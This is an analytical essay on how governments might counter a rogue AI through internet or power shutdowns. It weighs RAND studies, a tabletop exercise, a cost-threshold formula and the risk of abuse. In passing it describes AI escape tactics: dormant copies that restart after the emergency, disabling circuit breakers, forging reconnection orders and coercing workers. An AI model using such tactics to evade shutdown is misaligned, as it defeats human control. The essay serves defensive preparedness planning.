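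### What a global shutdown could achieve

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three ways to counter an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue one. The paper considers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable.

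A global internet shutdown would be very hard because the internet has no central switch, and many organisations in many countries would have to act at almost the same time. It would also be incomplete, since data can usually travel by another route, and a capable AI might be better than people at finding one. A shutdown would severely harm people if they had not prepared. Even a successful one would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

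Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and leaves out narrower measures, such as cutting power to data centres. The analysis is therefore good evidence against relying on a last-minute global shutdown, but it offers little evidence about smaller ones. Gruetzemacher adds that partial disruption could help, although the AI would probably continue to spread.

A disconnection would also have to last until the AI is removed. If people reconnected while copies were still hidden on their computers, the AI would start spreading again from roughly where it stopped. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might leave dormant copies that restart when the news reports that the emergency is over. That is speculative, but ordinary malware already waits for a signal or a date. The surest remedy would be to replace the network equipment and computers, which few countries could do quickly.

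The comparison between time to survive and time to recover applies here too. If removing an AI takes six weeks and a country's food and water services can last two weeks without the internet, the country will have to reconnect four weeks before the removal is finished. It might be able to reconnect in stages, starting with equipment that engineers have rebuilt, but somebody would have to choose the order beforehand.

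Disconnecting one country or region may be more practical than a global shutdown. Vermeer thinks that local, regional and national responses agreed in advance could be faster than a single global one and do less damage. In Iran, shops have continued to take cards while the country was without foreign connections for weeks. Cutting those connections keeps out an AI that is abroad, but any copies already on domestic computers can still spread over the domestic network.

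A region that isolates itself early enough could also help others after an AI emergency, as Australia and New Zealand helped Tonga. It could offer clean computers, spare equipment and rested engineers. Few countries could isolate themselves today, because so many of their services run on foreign cloud companies' computers.

### What would stop working

A wide disconnection would immediately stop online banking, supermarket ordering and access to hospital records kept in a distant data centre. Most freezers and many pumps would keep working without the network.

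Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains or even their complete collapse. The record of individual companies is more encouraging. Maersk and Asahi kept most of their goods moving while their computers were down, but the phone networks around them still worked. Many phone calls now run over the internet, so disconnecting it could also prevent staff from placing orders by phone.

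So the third step is true of many services today, but that could change. A utility that has practised running in isolation would lose much less than one that has never tried. Services that exist only online are harder to protect, and the best option may be to keep a slower substitute, such as cash.

### Whether leaders would order it

RAND also ran a two-hour exercise about a crisis of this kind, repeating the same scenario four times starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president.

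In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, officials learn that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have no known motive, are spreading through computers worldwide, and have started taking control of factories.

Participants in every run questioned whether the United States was able to shut down connected machinery on a wide scale. They wanted to know which systems they could shut down separately, and which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. They also asked for:

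- a fast way to find out who or what was behind an attack
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- communications that would work if an AI had compromised the phone networks
- a detailed response plan, written before the crisis
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI

Not knowing who was responsible caused as much difficulty as the prospect of damage. Participants wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI had, and they could hardly do both. A government might therefore hesitate to disconnect, even if its services could run offline, because it didn't know who or what had attacked. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

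The exercise shows what participants felt they lacked, but it doesn't measure how often real leaders would refuse to disconnect. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In the second half, they learned for certain that an AI was responsible, which a real president might not learn for months. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the agreement between RAND's work and Gruetzemacher's is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were fully independent.

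MIRI's essay is more pessimistic. It argues that the main obstacle is trust, since no leader or group of experts commands respect across political parties and across the United States, Europe, Russia and China. Opponents of a shutdown would call the threat exaggerated, or invented as an excuse to take away people's freedom.

The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the US government considered cutting the whole country's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives. President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

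Refusing to risk lives for a tribute to an inventor was sensible, because the tribute would not have prevented any harm. A better comparison may be 11 September 2001, when American officials ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land before they knew how many planes the attackers had taken. About 4,500 aircraft landed within a few hours. The officials had three advantages that might all be missing with a harmful AI: one agency had clear authority, everyone could see the danger on television, and the country could manage without flights for a few days.

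Governments have also disconnected their own people over threats much smaller than one to humanity. Iran did it during protests, and Russia switches off mobile internet because of drones. In both countries the people who gave the orders kept the connections they needed, while most of the harm fell on others. The fourth step is therefore too strong as a general rule. Leaders have accepted heavy losses from disconnection when they expected to benefit and could protect the services that mattered most to them.

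### When disconnecting would be worthwhile

Refusing to disconnect isn't always a mistake. Let *C* be the cost of disconnecting, *H* the harm the AI would do if nobody disconnected, and *e* the share of that harm that disconnecting would avert. If the threat is real with probability *p*, disconnecting averts *peH* on average. It is worth doing when that is more than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*eH*)

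The table works this out for some invented values. The units could be anything, as long as *C* and *H* use the same ones.

| Situation | *C* | *H* | *e* | Disconnect if the threat is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services depend on the internet | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Services can run offline | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Services depend on the internet, and leaders act late | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 20% |
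| Services depend on the internet, but the shutdown is perfect | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |

If experts put the chance of a real threat at 2%, the leader of the country in the first row should stay connected and the leader of the country in the second should disconnect. Both leaders are reasoning correctly, but disconnecting would also have been worthwhile for the first country if it were less dependent on being connected.

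Waiting for proof gives a harmful AI time to spread. If the number of copies doubles every day, a week's delay multiplies it by 128, so disconnecting would probably avert less of the harm. As *e* falls, the threshold for disconnecting rises. A leader who waits for the probability to reach 5% may find that the threshold has risen to 20%.

Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule: authorities should take a measure once the damage from the AI exceeds roughly what the measure would cause. This leaves out how well the measure works. If disconnecting averts only a fifth of the harm, then even when the threat is certain, the harm has to be five times the damage from disconnecting to justify it. The rule also needs to count future damage, because disconnecting can't undo what the AI has already done.

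A wide shutdown is harder to justify when a less disruptive option exists. If cutting power to data centres causes a loss of 0.5 units and averts 15% of the harm from the AI, disconnecting everything causes a further loss of 9.5 units and averts only another 5% of the harm, or 50 units. The wide shutdown is then the better choice only if the threat is more than 19% likely. If services can run offline, the further loss is 0.5 units and the threshold falls to 1%.

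The formula becomes less useful when the possible harm is enormous. Someone who fears human extinction might set *H* at a million, which lowers the threshold in the first row to 0.005%. No one can reliably tell a threat with that probability from one that is ten times less likely, so the formula could justify disconnecting after almost any scare.

### False alarms and abuse

Making disconnection less disruptive would also make it more frequent. If there were 100 alarms over many years, each with a 1% chance of being real, the formula implies that a country whose services can run offline should disconnect every time, causing 100 units of harm in total. On average, one threat would be real, and disconnecting would avert 200 units of harm. The policy would therefore prevent more harm than it caused, even though about 99 of the 100 disconnections would be responses to false alarms.

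People would probably stop cooperating long before the hundredth disconnection. Companies might leave some connections open, and households might buy satellite terminals. If this cut the share of harm averted from 20% to 5%, the threshold would rise to 2%, and disconnecting for a 1% threat would no longer be worthwhile. Distinguishing real alarms from false ones more reliably could therefore be as valuable as having better fallbacks, which supports the RAND participants' request for faster analysis.

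The risk of abuse is a more serious objection, because abuse has already happened in Iran. A government that builds a national shutdown switch for AI emergencies could use it during an election or a strike, and citizens would struggle to check whether the emergency was real. Participants in two of RAND's runs raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches into many networked products.

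Gruetzemacher says that circuit breakers should disconnect by default if somebody tampers with them, so that an AI can't keep itself running by disabling them. But then anyone could cause an outage just by tampering with a breaker.

If each waterworks, hospital and bank can cut its own outside connections, as the isolation guidance for utilities recommends, society gets much of the protection without a central switch that could be used to silence the public. This approach would be slower, because thousands of operators would need to act on a warning at about the same time, and some would ignore it. A law could also reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a court or parliament to approve any national shutdown within days, and ending it automatically if they didn't.

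### The AI's own dependence on people

AI Impacts, a research group, responds to the fear that an advanced AI could suddenly kill everybody by pointing out that AI needs infrastructure too. AI runs on electricity from power stations that people operate and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with much of the knowledge in engineers' heads. An AI that killed the people who do this work would probably destroy itself.

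AI Impacts responds to several objections. An AI might learn to do all this work itself, but it would have to practise first, and people would find it easier to spot an AI making chips or running its own power grid than one lying about its aims. It might persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but they are numerous and live in many countries. An AI might also not care about its own survival, but then it would also have less reason to seek power.

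This is a fairly good argument that an AI with long-term plans would not wipe out humanity early on, but a much weaker reason to think people could stop an AI that was doing lesser harm. If chips last five years, the AI would not need new ones during a five-week crisis. People would also keep the power stations running because they need electricity themselves, which would keep the AI running too.

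Cutting the electricity to a whole country would stop most of the AI in it, but it would also stop water pumps and home ventilators. People died in Spain's 2025 blackout, although it lasted less than a day for most of the country. Gruetzemacher reserves power cuts on that scale for emergencies in which humanity would otherwise permanently lose control.

People could also lose this advantage over time, because an AI would need fewer human workers as power stations and chip factories rely more on robots and AI. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power systems keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a computer, and that autonomous robots stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Both safeguards would be easier to require now than after companies have installed millions of robots.

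### Hardening services or planning a shutdown

Governments might do more good by spending the money for a shutdown plan on making services harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences that could stop a hostile AI would also stop people who use AI to do harm, whereas keeping one company's AI under control would not.

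The table compares the two approaches using the earlier numbers and an assumed 1% chance that the threat is real. It gives the average loss if leaders make the better choice.

| Preparation | Better choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay connected | 10 |
| Offline operation cuts the cost of disconnecting from 10 to 1 | Disconnect | 9 |
| Hardening cuts the harm the AI could do by a fifth | Stay connected | 8 |
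| Both | Disconnect | 7.4 |

In the second row, the country loses 1 by disconnecting and still suffers 80% of the expected harm of 10. Hardening does better here because disconnecting averts so little of the harm. If disconnecting averted half of it, the loss would be 6, and preparing to disconnect would be the better investment.

In practice the two overlap a lot. A well controller that runs safely without instructions helps a town during a disconnection and also limits what an intruder can do by cutting the link. The same equipment is useful in storms and phone outages, so a town has reason to want it even if it doesn't believe in rogue AI. Gruetzemacher considers this kind of preparation easier to agree on politically than slowing AI development. Such preparation might also discourage an AI from resisting human control, because leaders who know their country can survive a shutdown are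 more likely to order one.

Proposals for a shutdown plan are still at an early stage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, sets out a framework that stresses readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although no government has acted on their findings. Others have proposed an international switch for AI, which the United States, China, Britain and other countries would build together. The switch would apply to AI data centres and leave the internet running, but cloud companies would have to know who their customers were and what those customers were running.

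A plan to disconnect a whole country would need to protect essential records as well as power, water and food. Banks and governments would have to keep copies that are usable offline, so that people could prove who they are, what they own and how much money is in their accounts. Engineers would need to know which parts of the network to restore first, and how to recognise a genuine order to reconnect when an AI might be able to forge one.

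They would also need a way to receive it. Officials who switched off a country's internet would have the same problem as Rogers' engineers in 2022, but with every utility, bank and phone company at once, unless they had already given those organisations radios or another separate link and practised using it.
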